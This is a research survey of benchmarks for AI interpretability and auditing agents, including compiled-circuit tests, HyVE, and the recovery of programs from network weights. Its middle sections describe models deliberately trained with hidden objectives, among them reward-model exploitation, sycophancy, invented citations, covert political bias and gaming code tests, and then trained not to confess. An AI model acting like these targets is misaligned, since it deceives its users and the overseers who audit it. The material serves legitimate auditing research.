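The agent would therefore see ten correct capitals about half the time and report that the function returns capitals. It would need to test 42 random countries to bring the chance of missing the exception below 5%.

A better plan is to test one country from each inhabited continent, which is certain to find the exception within six queries. But this works only if the agent has considered that an exception might cover a whole continent. The same six countries could easily miss an exception for landlocked countries, or for names beginning with S.

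One odd result doesn't show which inputs the exception covers, either. If Peru returns "undefined", the exception might cover South America, Spanish-speaking countries or countries on the Pacific. Chile belongs to all three groups, so testing it wouldn't help tell them apart. Brazil is in South America but is neither Spanish-speaking nor on the Pacific, so testing it would distinguish the first possibility from the other two.

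FIND's unit test penalises a missed exception only lightly. Two of the ten test cases come from the exception, so a description that leaves it out can still get the other eight right.

Even a perfect description of a FIND function covers only its inputs and outputs. Networks that add three numbers in different orders, for example, would all have the same correct description. Testing whether an agent can tell them apart requires networks whose internal steps are known.

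### Transformers compiled from programs

One way to get such a network is to write a program and turn it into a transformer. This needs a programming language whose instructions match what transformers do. RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has two kinds of instruction. Elementwise instructions calculate something at each position separately, as an MLP does. Select-aggregate instructions move information between positions, as an attention head does. "Select" marks which positions each position should read from, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions.

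*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An elementwise instruction first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. A select-aggregate instruction then averages these marks over the current and earlier positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
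| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr is a compiler that converts RASP programs into transformer weights without any training. It works in six steps:

1. It lays out the program as a graph of operations running from the input tokens to the output.
2. It lists the values that each operation could return.
3. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate operation into an attention block.
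4. It assigns these blocks to layers, so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own separate place in the vector that the transformer keeps for each position.
6. It writes out the weights.

For the program above, the vector has 14 entries: twelve for the input, one for the mark for "x" and one for the fraction. The first MLP calculates the mark and the second attention layer calculates the fraction. The other two layers do nothing, and exist only because attention and MLP layers have to alternate. Every component, including the idle layers, therefore has a known correct description.

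Compiled networks are unrealistically easy to interpret. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own place in the activation vector. An agent could find the working parts by looking for nonzero values, but this method would not help it with a trained network.

### Retraining compiled networks to look natural

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to keep the known circuit but get rid of the unnatural weights. They trained a new transformer to copy each compiled one internally as well as in its outputs. The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, where the compiled one usually has one or two. Before training, the researchers assigned each head in the compiled network to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, which left some heads spare. Training then penalised the new network for three things:

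- giving the wrong output when it runs normally
- giving a different output from the compiled network when both undergo the same interchange intervention on matching components
- changing its output when an intervention replaces the activation of a spare component

Earlier work had used only the first two penalties, so components outside the intended circuit could still affect the output. Suppose the program calculates 3*x* + 2, and the assigned component correctly supplies 3*x*. Two spare components could add *x* and −*x* to the output. These contributions cancel, even when someone intervenes on the assigned component, so the answers are right. But each spare component affects the output, so the supposed circuit is incomplete. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained without the third penalty did have influential components outside the intended circuit. They trained their 16 main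 networks with the penalty until every intervention in the validation data had the intended result.

The collection has 86 networks. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26 of them from examples, and the programs for another 59 came from TracrBench, a set of programs generated with language models. The last network implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit, with one head to detect the repeated name, one S-inhibition head and one name mover instead of the original 26 heads. Khan and colleagues later used networks from this collection to build AgenticInterpBench, a test for agents that explain circuits. A language model can also create a network with a known program by writing its weights directly.

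Gupta and colleagues checked in two ways whether the retrained networks resemble ordinary ones. In one example they plot, the retrained network's weights have almost the same distribution as those of a network trained normally on the same task, while the compiled network's distribution looks quite different. They also ran ACDC, an automated localisation method, on the retrained, normal and compiled versions of several networks and removed the parts it identified as unimportant. The retrained networks' accuracy then tracked the normal networks' accuracy more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did.

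### How certain the known circuits are

The circuits in InterpBench are not entirely certain. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' activations with their averages, only components in the circuit affected the output. When they set activations to zero (zero ablation), some components outside the circuit also had an effect. They note that this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, although many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. This may be partly because the third penalty allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant amount. Replacing its activation with one from another input leaves the constant in place, but setting it to zero removes it. An agent that relied on zero ablation could therefore report a real effect that the answer key doesn't include.

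The answer key may also be unreliable when agents write their own test inputs. Training made the spare components constant on inputs from the task, but not necessarily on other inputs, so the key applies less to what an agent observes as its inputs become more unusual.

Gupta and colleagues also found very small gradients in the retrained networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfect accuracy. They suggest that these small gradients are why some gradient-based localisation methods did badly. A method can apparently fail on InterpBench because of how the researchers trained the networks, so failures need careful interpretation, as successes do.

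The procedure doesn't work for every program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 more programs. In 21 cases the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight. The programs that fail are probably the more complicated ones, so the surviving networks are probably easier to explain than networks trained on a random set of programs would be.

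These networks are also tiny, and each performs one task. In a full-size language model, an agent has to separate the circuit it is studying from many others that use the same components.

### Language models trained to hide a behaviour

Researchers can get ground truth in a full-size language model by training a behaviour into it and then seeing whether an investigator can find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test, called an auditing game. Researchers first taught the target model about errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model then did whatever it had learned that reward models favour, including things its own training had never rewarded. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that in a version of the target based on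 Claude Haiku 3.5, this one hidden motivation produced dozens of oddities, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips.

Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective. People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer, but agents can start afresh as many times as the experimenters want.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent that played the same game and could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran it many times in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Much of that gain could come from making more attempts, since four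 independent runs at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time. The combining agent would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so the rates may be higher than they would be on a new case. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning, so it is hard to say how much an agent learned from the network itself and how much from its training data.

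A later version of the game gave agents no access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In this version, agents that could read the descriptions found the root cause of the target's behaviour more often than agents with other tools. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, gives their success rate as 12–15%, four to five times that of the baselines. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

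Anthropic's 2025 work also included two agents with narrower tasks. One wrote tests for a behaviour researchers named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. The other held many conversations with a model to look for anything concerning, and found seven of ten implanted behaviours, although a person had to read the transcripts it flagged.

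### AuditBench

A single target can't show whether a tool works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into two models, one using chats that demonstrate it and the other using documents that describe it. They then made two versions of each of these 28 models, using a different method for each version to train it not to confess. One method worked better than the other.

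The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model then judged whether any of the ten was right. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs, and the success rate is the share of runs with at least one correct guess.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied openings at a time, and the target continued each as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This often brought out material that the target had learned to withhold in conversation. On models trained with documents and the weaker method of training against confession, the success rate was 86.6%.

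Allowing ten guesses makes the test fairly generous. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten without investigating and succeed 71% of the time. The investigator didn't receive the list, so its scores do reflect some investigation, but a newer model that had seen the published list could score higher without being a better investigator.

Tools that look inside the target did less well. On the easiest group of models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with one of these tools. On models with stronger training against confession, such tools reduced the success rate by almost four percentage points. A tool that steered the target towards honesty had the lowest success rate of all, 22.3%, because the target often admitted to problems it didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

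Some of this is due to the particular tools used. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved form of honesty steering that found 83–91% of hidden behaviours in models trained on documents, compared with 42–44% for chat alone. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. An investigator using it succeeded in 59% of runs across all 56 models.

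But Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence often didn't lead to the right hypothesis. One target wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating on tests. In another case, summaries of earlier conversations described a model growing more enthusiastic during a chat, and the investigator took this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easy compared with generating the right one. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model even at the time, and a stronger one might well have made the connection.

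### Why a behaviour is not a mechanism

A correct answer in AuditBench describes what a model does, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An investigator can reach this answer through conversation alone, and the best tool in the original tests did not use activations. Like a label for what activates a neuron, such an answer can be used to predict responses to inputs but not the effects of interventions.

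The builders don't know the mechanism either. They know what they trained the model on and can confirm that it shows the behaviour, but training determined which components produce it. AuditBench has the same correct answer for a model that learned flattery from chats and one that learned it from documents. The two might work quite differently inside, but an agent that explained the difference would not score higher.

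The winning answer in the hidden-objective game is the common cause of many behaviours, so identifying individual behaviours is not enough. Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to a reconstruction of the game's target model and asked it 100 questions. Its answers disclosed 16 of its 52 trained or related behaviours, but none stated that it was trying to please reward models. An investigator would still have to work out what those 16 behaviours had in common.

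Even the common cause, that the model tries to do what reward models favour, isn't a mechanism hypothesis as defined here. It explains the chocolate and the requests for tips, but doesn't identify where the network represents what reward models favour or how that representation changes the next token. Testing a hypothesis at that level would require interventions, and the game has no known answers to check their results against.

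### Answers that someone wrote first

In all of these tests, the correct answer was known before the agent began. FIND's functions imitate things researchers had already observed in networks, such as neurons that respond to two unrelated concepts. AuditBench's behaviours are ones its makers could describe well enough to generate training data. GPT-4 wrote some of InterpBench's programs, but it worked from examples and used a language that people had designed to describe transformers.

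Success therefore shows that an agent can find a mechanism, or a behaviour, that someone had already thought of. This ability is useful, and a wrong answer is much easier to recognise here than in an ordinary network. But a trained network's mechanism need not be one that people find natural. For example, the addition network that Pîslar and colleagues studied seemed to represent different quantities for different inputs. InterpBench's training would penalise a network for doing this, since each component has to match one fixed step of the program. An agent that knew every published mechanism but could propose no others might do very well on such tests.

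## Explaining circuits compiled from known programs

In June 2026, Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench to test whether an agent can explain a circuit component by component. It uses compiled circuits, in which every component has a known function. The team also built HyVE ("hypothesize, validate, explain"), an agent for the task.

### What the agent has to explain

AgenticInterpBench uses 84 of the small transformers that Gupta and colleagues retrained from compiled programs. Khan and colleagues left out the IOI networks because an agent might remember the published circuit. The 84 circuits contain 163 components (120 MLPs and 43 attention heads). The average circuit has about two components, and the largest has ten.

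For each circuit, the agent receives the network, five examples of inputs and outputs, and a list of the components that matter. It doesn't see the program or a description of the task. It has to give each component a role tag, describe in a sentence what the component does in this task, and say what the whole network does. There are five tags:

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
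| Mapper | Changes the value at each position separately, for example by squaring it | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals into one | MLP | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions as a count, fraction or total | Attention head | 32 |
| Indicator | Marks whether a token has some property | MLP | 15 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

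The correct tags and descriptions come from the programs. Gupta and colleagues recorded which program variable each trained component implements, so Khan and colleagues could look up the variable and write down its role.

Tags are easy to score because each is either right or wrong, but they are also fairly easy to guess. An agent that called every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%) without running any experiments.

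Descriptions are harder to guess and to score. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each component description with the reference and give it 0 if it is wrong, 0.5 if it is partly right and 1 if it is right. The lower of the two scores counts. The same models mark the description of the whole task as right or wrong. On a sample of ten tasks, they agreed well with two graduate students. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions.

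### How HyVE investigates a component

HyVE takes the components one at a time and works through a loop:

1. Observe. It plans some measurements, such as attention patterns or activations on different tokens, writes Python code to make them, and summarises the results. It makes no interventions at this stage.
2. Hypothesise. It states what the component computes, which positions it reads, and what it contributes to later components.
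3. Validate. It predicts the result of an intervention, writes and runs the code, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions say to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous.
4. Revise. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE goes back to step 2 with a record of what failed. It can try three hypotheses per component. If none of them passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

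HyVE therefore chooses its own inputs, interventions and revisions, but its designers fixed the order of the steps and the maximum number of rounds.

HyVE receives the five tags only after it has finished this loop for every component. Khan and colleagues expected that showing the tags earlier would make the descriptions fit the tags better but also limit the agent to five kinds of idea. The tags exist only to make scoring easier, and a researcher studying an ordinary network would have no such list.

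### The running fraction of "x"

One of the circuits, frac_prevs, is the running-fraction program from the previous section. It has two components, an MLP in the first layer that marks each "x" and an attention head in the second layer that averages the marks.

Khan and colleagues traced HyVE's work on the first MLP with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone. HyVE recorded the MLP's output on "x", "a", "b" and "c" and measured the distances between the output vectors. The output for "x" was about 2.65 from the others, which were 0.04 to 0.07 from each other. HyVE then hypothesised that the MLP detects whether a token is "x" and writes the same signal at every position.

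To test this, HyVE replaced the MLP's output on an "x" with its output on another token, and then did the reverse. Suppose the input is "c", "x", "a", for which the correct outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. If we patch the second position with the MLP's output on a "c", the hypothesis predicts that the network will behave as if the input contained no "x" at all:

| What the first MLP does | Output at position 1 | Output at position 2 | Output at position 3 |
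|---|---|---|---|
| Marks each "x" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Already holds the running fraction, which a later head reads from the current position | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing relevant | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Outputs that stayed at 1/2 and 1/3 would refute the hypothesis. Checking the third position as well as the patched one is necessary to distinguish an MLP that marks each "x" from one that has already calculated the fraction. HyVE's two patches had normalised effects of about 0.97 and 0.99, close to a complete switch, and it accepted the hypothesis. It later chose the correct tag, "indicator", and correctly described the whole task.

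HyVE did less well on the attention head. It correctly described the head as combining the marks into a running fraction, but added that the head attends more to positions containing "x". The program gives all positions equal weight, so this description got half credit.

Simple arithmetic is also evidence against HyVE's version. For "c", "x", "a", the equally weighted average of the marks 0, 1 and 0 is 1/3. If the head gave the "x" twice as much weight as each of the others, the average would be 2/4, and the network would output 1/2. HyVE had examples of correct outputs that could have exposed this problem.

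HyVE proposed replacing the head's output with its average and checking that the damage varied with the fraction of "x" tokens. This test could not show whether the head weights the positions equally, because any head that helps compute the fraction would pass.

The answer key has a weakness here too, because Gupta and colleagues trained each head to have the right effect on the output but didn't constrain how the head achieves it. In a different circuit, a head might produce the right result with an attention pattern that isn't in the program. An agent that described this pattern accurately could then lose marks.

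frac_prevs is also a well-known example. Lindner and colleagues used it throughout their 2023 paper on Tracr and named the first variable "is_x", the same name that appears in HyVE's hypothesis, so Claude may have partly remembered the answer.

### Scores for four backbones

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four backbones. One is Qwen3-Coder, a relatively small model with downloadable weights, and the other three are commercial models. All four are older than the leading models of December 2026.

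| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without an error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are the least informative results, despite looking the most impressive, because guessing by component type already scores 0.64. Qwen scored 0.67, barely above that guess, and its descriptions were mostly wrong. Claude scored 0.79, about 40% of the way from the guess to a perfect score.

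The three commercial models were better at describing what a network does than what its components do. Gemini identified the task 83% of the time, but its component descriptions scored only 0.59. Task descriptions are probably easier because the agent can work them out from the examples. HyVE's instructions tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood the circuit.

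The ranking of the commercial models is somewhat uncertain. When Khan and colleagues repeated the runs three times on 31 of the tasks, the standard deviation of task accuracy was 0.04 for GPT-5.4, 0.05 for Claude and 0.01 for Gemini. Claude and Gemini scored 0.58 and 0.59 on component descriptions, a difference too small to matter.

The runs were cheap. All 84 circuits cost about $148 with Claude and $34 with Gemini, or $1.76 and $0.40 per circuit.

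### Where the runs failed

Khan and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by rating each stage separately on 17 components. They first checked whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observations. For each commercial model, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully and one followed in part. For Qwen, only 7 followed fully. Qwen tended to make a general observation, such as that an MLP was highly active, and then add details that it had no evidence for.

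These ratings show only that the models rarely ignored or contradicted what they had measured, not that they usually guessed right, since a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong. One of the researchers did all the rating, which is another reason for some caution.

The planned experiments were worse than the hypotheses. Two people rated whether each experiment would test its hypothesis, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the lower rating counted. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The raters often disagreed on this question (kappa = 0.37), so small differences between models are not informative.

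In one case the network was a spam detector whose MLP checked each word against a list of keywords. HyVE hypothesised that the MLP combined information from earlier words. It then planned to disable the MLP on spam words and see whether performance fell. Performance should fall whether the MLP uses one word or many, so the experiment would not have tested the mistaken part of the hypothesis.

GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. Common mistakes included giving arrays the wrong shape, misusing the library functions, and miscounting positions by one because of the special token at the start of each sequence. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments were weaker.

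HyVE can correct its code and try up to five times at each stage, so GPT-5.4's 52% success rate doesn't mean that half of its experiments failed. If every attempt failed independently with probability 0.48, all five would fail only 0.48⁵ ≈ 2.5% of the time. Yet GPT-5.4 left more components without a supported hypothesis than the other commercial models. Khan and colleagues attribute this to failed code, which would mean the errors were concentrated in certain experiments. Another possible cause is that better experiments refute more hypotheses.

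The number of supported hypotheses is a poor measure of success on its own. Claude reached a supported hypothesis more reliably than any other backbone, but its descriptions scored only 0.58. HyVE probably accepted many incomplete or wrong hypotheses because the tests were too easy to pass.

### How much comes from the first guess

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without the validation stage. In this version, the agent observes each component, makes one hypothesis and keeps it. The scores fell, but not by much:

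| Backbone | Tags, full HyVE | Tags, no validation | Descriptions, full HyVE | Descriptions, no validation | Tasks, full HyVE | Tasks, no validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

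Component descriptions based only on HyVE's first hypothesis, which it formed before making any intervention, reached 88% to 98% of its full score, depending on the backbone.

Validation added little even though the first guesses left much to correct. Without it, Claude's descriptions scored 0.51 out of 1 and GPT-5.4's scored 0.45. Validation raised those scores by only 0.07 and 0.01. The loop is meant to catch wrong hypotheses, but it seems to have missed most of them.

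Validation looks more useful when we account for how easy the tags are to guess. Gemini's tag score was above the guessing baseline of 0.64 by 0.05 without validation and by 0.12 with it, so more than half of its advantage over guessing came from validation. Validation also raised task accuracy by 10 percentage points for Claude and 14 for Gemini.

Removing the observation stage instead had effects of a similar size. Claude's task accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.57 and Gemini's from 0.83 to 0.73, while GPT-5.4's component descriptions improved very slightly.

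No version removes both stages and shows the model only the examples and the names of the components. I expect such a version would do fairly well. Someone who saw "c", "x", "a" become 0, 1/2, 1/3, and knew that the circuit had an early MLP and a later attention head, could guess that the MLP marks each "x" and the head averages the marks.

Many of the other circuits are easier still. Going by Gupta and colleagues' task descriptions, at least 40 of the 84 networks apply one function to each element, such as doubling it, taking its cosine or checking whether it is prime. If a single MLP performs the whole computation, describing that component is the same as describing the task, which the examples already show.

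The programs are also close to what a language model would suggest. To choose the algorithms that supply most of the benchmark, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, asked language models for ideas, picked the suitable ones, and added some from earlier research. GPT-4 wrote correct code for only 49 of the 121 algorithms, so people wrote the rest, but most of the ideas came from language models. A language model's first guess is therefore likely to be more accurate on these programs than on mechanisms learned in training.

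An intervention gives a reason to believe a hypothesis even when the first guess is right, but the scores don't reflect this benefit. Khan and colleagues say that nobody should accept an explanation of a mechanism without a causal test. One could measure the benefit by comparing the accuracy of hypotheses that passed validation with the accuracy of those that never did. If the first group were much more accurate, validation would be worthwhile even if it never changed a description.

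### Claude Code without a fixed procedure

The fixed loop at least makes the agent run experiments. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, with the same Claude model and the same information but no required steps. It made a causal intervention in only 15 tasks. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

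Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time, but HyVE did better on tags and component descriptions. This fits the ablation results, in which interventions mattered little for naming the task and somewhat more for explaining the parts. Haklay and colleagues' circuit agent also only tied with a one-shot labeller.

It would be hard to tell from the final answers alone which of Claude Code's explanations were based on an intervention, so Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to people reviewing an agent's work.

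### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, uses to answer prompts such as "12+30+7=". The circuit comes from *All for One*, in which Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest amount of computation that still gives the right answer.

Mamidanna and colleagues first prevented the tokens from sharing information in the early layers by replacing the vector at each position with its average over many prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The model could still process each number separately. Accuracy held up when they did this for the first 15 layers but collapsed when they extended it to 16. They then found that the last token needed information from the other positions in only two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from 0). The later layers could finish the sum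 using only the vector at the last position. This reduced model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right.

The result suggests that Llama brings all three numbers to the last token and adds them there. A model that processes text from left to right might instead have added the first two numbers early and stored the subtotal at the second number's position.

This work didn't say what each component does, so Khan and colleagues chose ten components and worked out reference roles by hand, using 99 prompts that the model answered correctly. They deliberately included four late components that seem to hold the answer but aren't needed for it:

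| Component (layer.head) | Reference role | Accuracy when it alone is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Brings the first number to the last token | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | Brings the second number | 37% |
| Head 15.3 | Brings the third number | 75% |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for the third number | 98% |
| Head 16.1 | Second backup for the third number | No drop |
| MLP 20 | Prepares information used in the sum | 74% |
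| MLP 29 | Points towards the answer but is redundant | 100% |
| MLP 31 | Points towards the answer but is redundant | 99% |
| Head 26.3 | Points towards the answer but is redundant | 100% |
| Head 28.18 | Points towards the answer but is redundant | 100% |

Three people rated HyVE's descriptions against these roles. With Claude as the backbone, eight of the ten were correct and two were partly correct. With GPT-5.4, six were correct, three partly correct and one wrong. With Gemini, one was correct, two partly correct and seven wrong.

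Gemini's main error was to treat signals that correlate with the answer as causes of it. MLP 31 shows how this can happen. Removing it reduced accuracy by only one percentage point, but it looks like the place where the model writes its answer. When Khan and colleagues applied the logit lens to its output, the correct answer was among the top five tokens 57% of the time. The individual numbers and their partial sums scored almost as highly, so the signal wasn't specific to the answer.

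Gemini had produced the best descriptions on the compiled circuits, by a very small margin, but did worst here. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but a difference of 8 correct to 1 is hard to attribute to chance. The compiled circuits probably did little to reveal the problem because nearly every component on the agent's list does something necessary. HyVE's standard instructions describe the listed components as causally relevant, which is misleading for four of these ten. If Khan and colleagues kept that wording for Llama, it may have contributed to Gemini's mistake.

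Claude's work on head 16.1 is the best example of the loop working. HyVE first hypothesised that this head was a main route for the third number and predicted that accuracy would fall sharply without it, but accuracy didn't fall. HyVE then proposed that the head was a backup, so removing it would reduce accuracy only if the other routes were also missing. When it removed heads 15.3 and 15.31 along with this one, accuracy dropped much further. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy was 41% without heads 15.3 and 15.31 and 12% without all three.

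In this case the intervention corrected the first guess. The attention pattern alone couldn't have shown whether the head was a main route or a backup, since both kinds attend to the third number.

The Llama scores measure agreement with one team's analysis, so they are less certain than scores on compiled circuits. Ziyu Yao worked on both the original study and HyVE. Memorization is less of a concern than usual, because the original study came out after the three backbones' reported training cutoffs and didn't include the component roles.

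### A supplied circuit and small programs

In all of these tests, the agent received the list of components to explain. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs, and HyVE had to consider only ten of them. Earlier work had already identified these components and split the network into parts that suit this kind of explanation. HyVE had no step for finding components that the earlier work might have missed.

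The compiled programs are also small. The parts of a circuit with only one or two components can interact in few ways, and most programs use fewer steps than the human analysis of IOI needed. HyVE writes a short account of how information passes from one component to the next, but Khan and colleagues don't score it. An agent could therefore describe every component correctly, get the connections between them wrong, and still get a perfect score.

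## Recovering a program from the weights alone

HyVE studied components by running the network and changing its activations. In principle a researcher could skip those experiments, because a network's weights fully determine what it does. In November 2026 several groups tested whether language models can work out a mechanism from the weights alone.

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) started and named weight-space programming in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. In this approach, a general-purpose language model reads or changes a network's weights by reasoning about what each part computes or should compute, without any training. The term covers both writing a program into weights, which produces a network that performs a described task, and reading a program out of weights, which produces an account of what they compute. Only reading therefore yields a mechanism hypothesis.

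A model can be much better at reading than at writing. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested both and did not let models run the networks in the reading tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored fairly close to Claude Opus 5.5 at reading (0.67 against 0.74, out of 1) but far below it at writing (0.37 against 0.83). GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest on both, with 0.93 for reading and 0.86 for writing.

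The experiments also differ in what the agent may use. Honnibal (2026), in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, pointed out that Takehi and colleagues sometimes gave the agent only a printed list of weights and sometimes let it write Python. In their best-known experiment, which repaired a small Qwen language model, the agent could also run the Qwen model on practice problems.

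### Writing a Breakout player

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing into a wall of bricks. Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, to write the weights of a network that plays a miniature version. Astra had the game's source code but no tools, and had to answer in a single reply. The network takes a 10×10 grid with six kinds of object as input and has two hidden layers of 32 units, for a total of 20,486 weights. Astra's network scored 517. A network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning method, although better-tuned PPO can probably score far higher.

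In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. To rule out recall, they also invented a mirrored version of the game and an upside-down one. Astra's networks for these versions averaged 515, while its network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on them.

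Goworek and colleagues then asked several models for the same policy as a Python program. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a program that scored 580 but a network that scored 31. Astra's program scored 696 and its networks averaged 457. Models could therefore devise a good strategy before they could put it into weights. On handwritten digits, which no short program recognises well, Astra's networks classified 50% of images correctly. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82% accuracy, and ordinary training gives 97%. Models seem to write weights by designing a program and then compiling it, a step that Tracr does mechanically for RASP programs.

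### Translating the network back into Python

If Astra's network is a compiled program, it should be possible to decompile it. Goworek and colleagues gave this task to two agents, one running on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on Astra. Each agent worked in its own folder and received the weights, the architecture, the game's rules and source code, and a description of the inputs and outputs. The agents could analyse the weights with Python, but they could not run the network or any of its layers on an input, simulate the game, use the web or look outside the folder. These restrictions were only instructions, but another agent later checked for violations and found none.

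Claude finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. They described the same policy:

1. Two units in the first layer work out which way the ball is moving.
2. Four more predict the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the side walls.
3. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

Suppose the ball moves one column and one row at each step and turns back at the walls. The columns run from 0 to 9, and the ball is in column 7, five rows above the paddle and moving right. It will pass through columns 8, 9, 8 and 7 and reach the paddle's row in column 6. If the paddle is in column 7, this policy moves the paddle left towards column 6, whereas a policy that chased the ball would move it right. Neither agent found any connection from the bricks to the output, so the network ignores the bricks when it moves the paddle.

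Goworek and colleagues compared each of the two recovered programs with the network in 49,189 game states, and both chose the same move as the network every time. Over 1,000 games, the programs averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network.

Perfect agreement is less surprising if the network plays sensibly, because an agent that has read the rules could guess that a good player predicts where the ball will land, and two good players will often make the same move. Networks that play badly provide better evidence. The same agents decompiled Breakout networks by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 336, 14 and 1 respectively. Their programs again matched the networks in every state tested, including the mistakes, and guessing a sensible strategy would not reproduce a network that scores 1. The agents also decompiled Astra's network correctly when they knew nothing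 about the game. They inferred that the inputs formed a 10×10 grid, and Claude identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

The agents were therefore reading the weights. But these weights are unusually easy to read:

| Breakout network | Share of weights set | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

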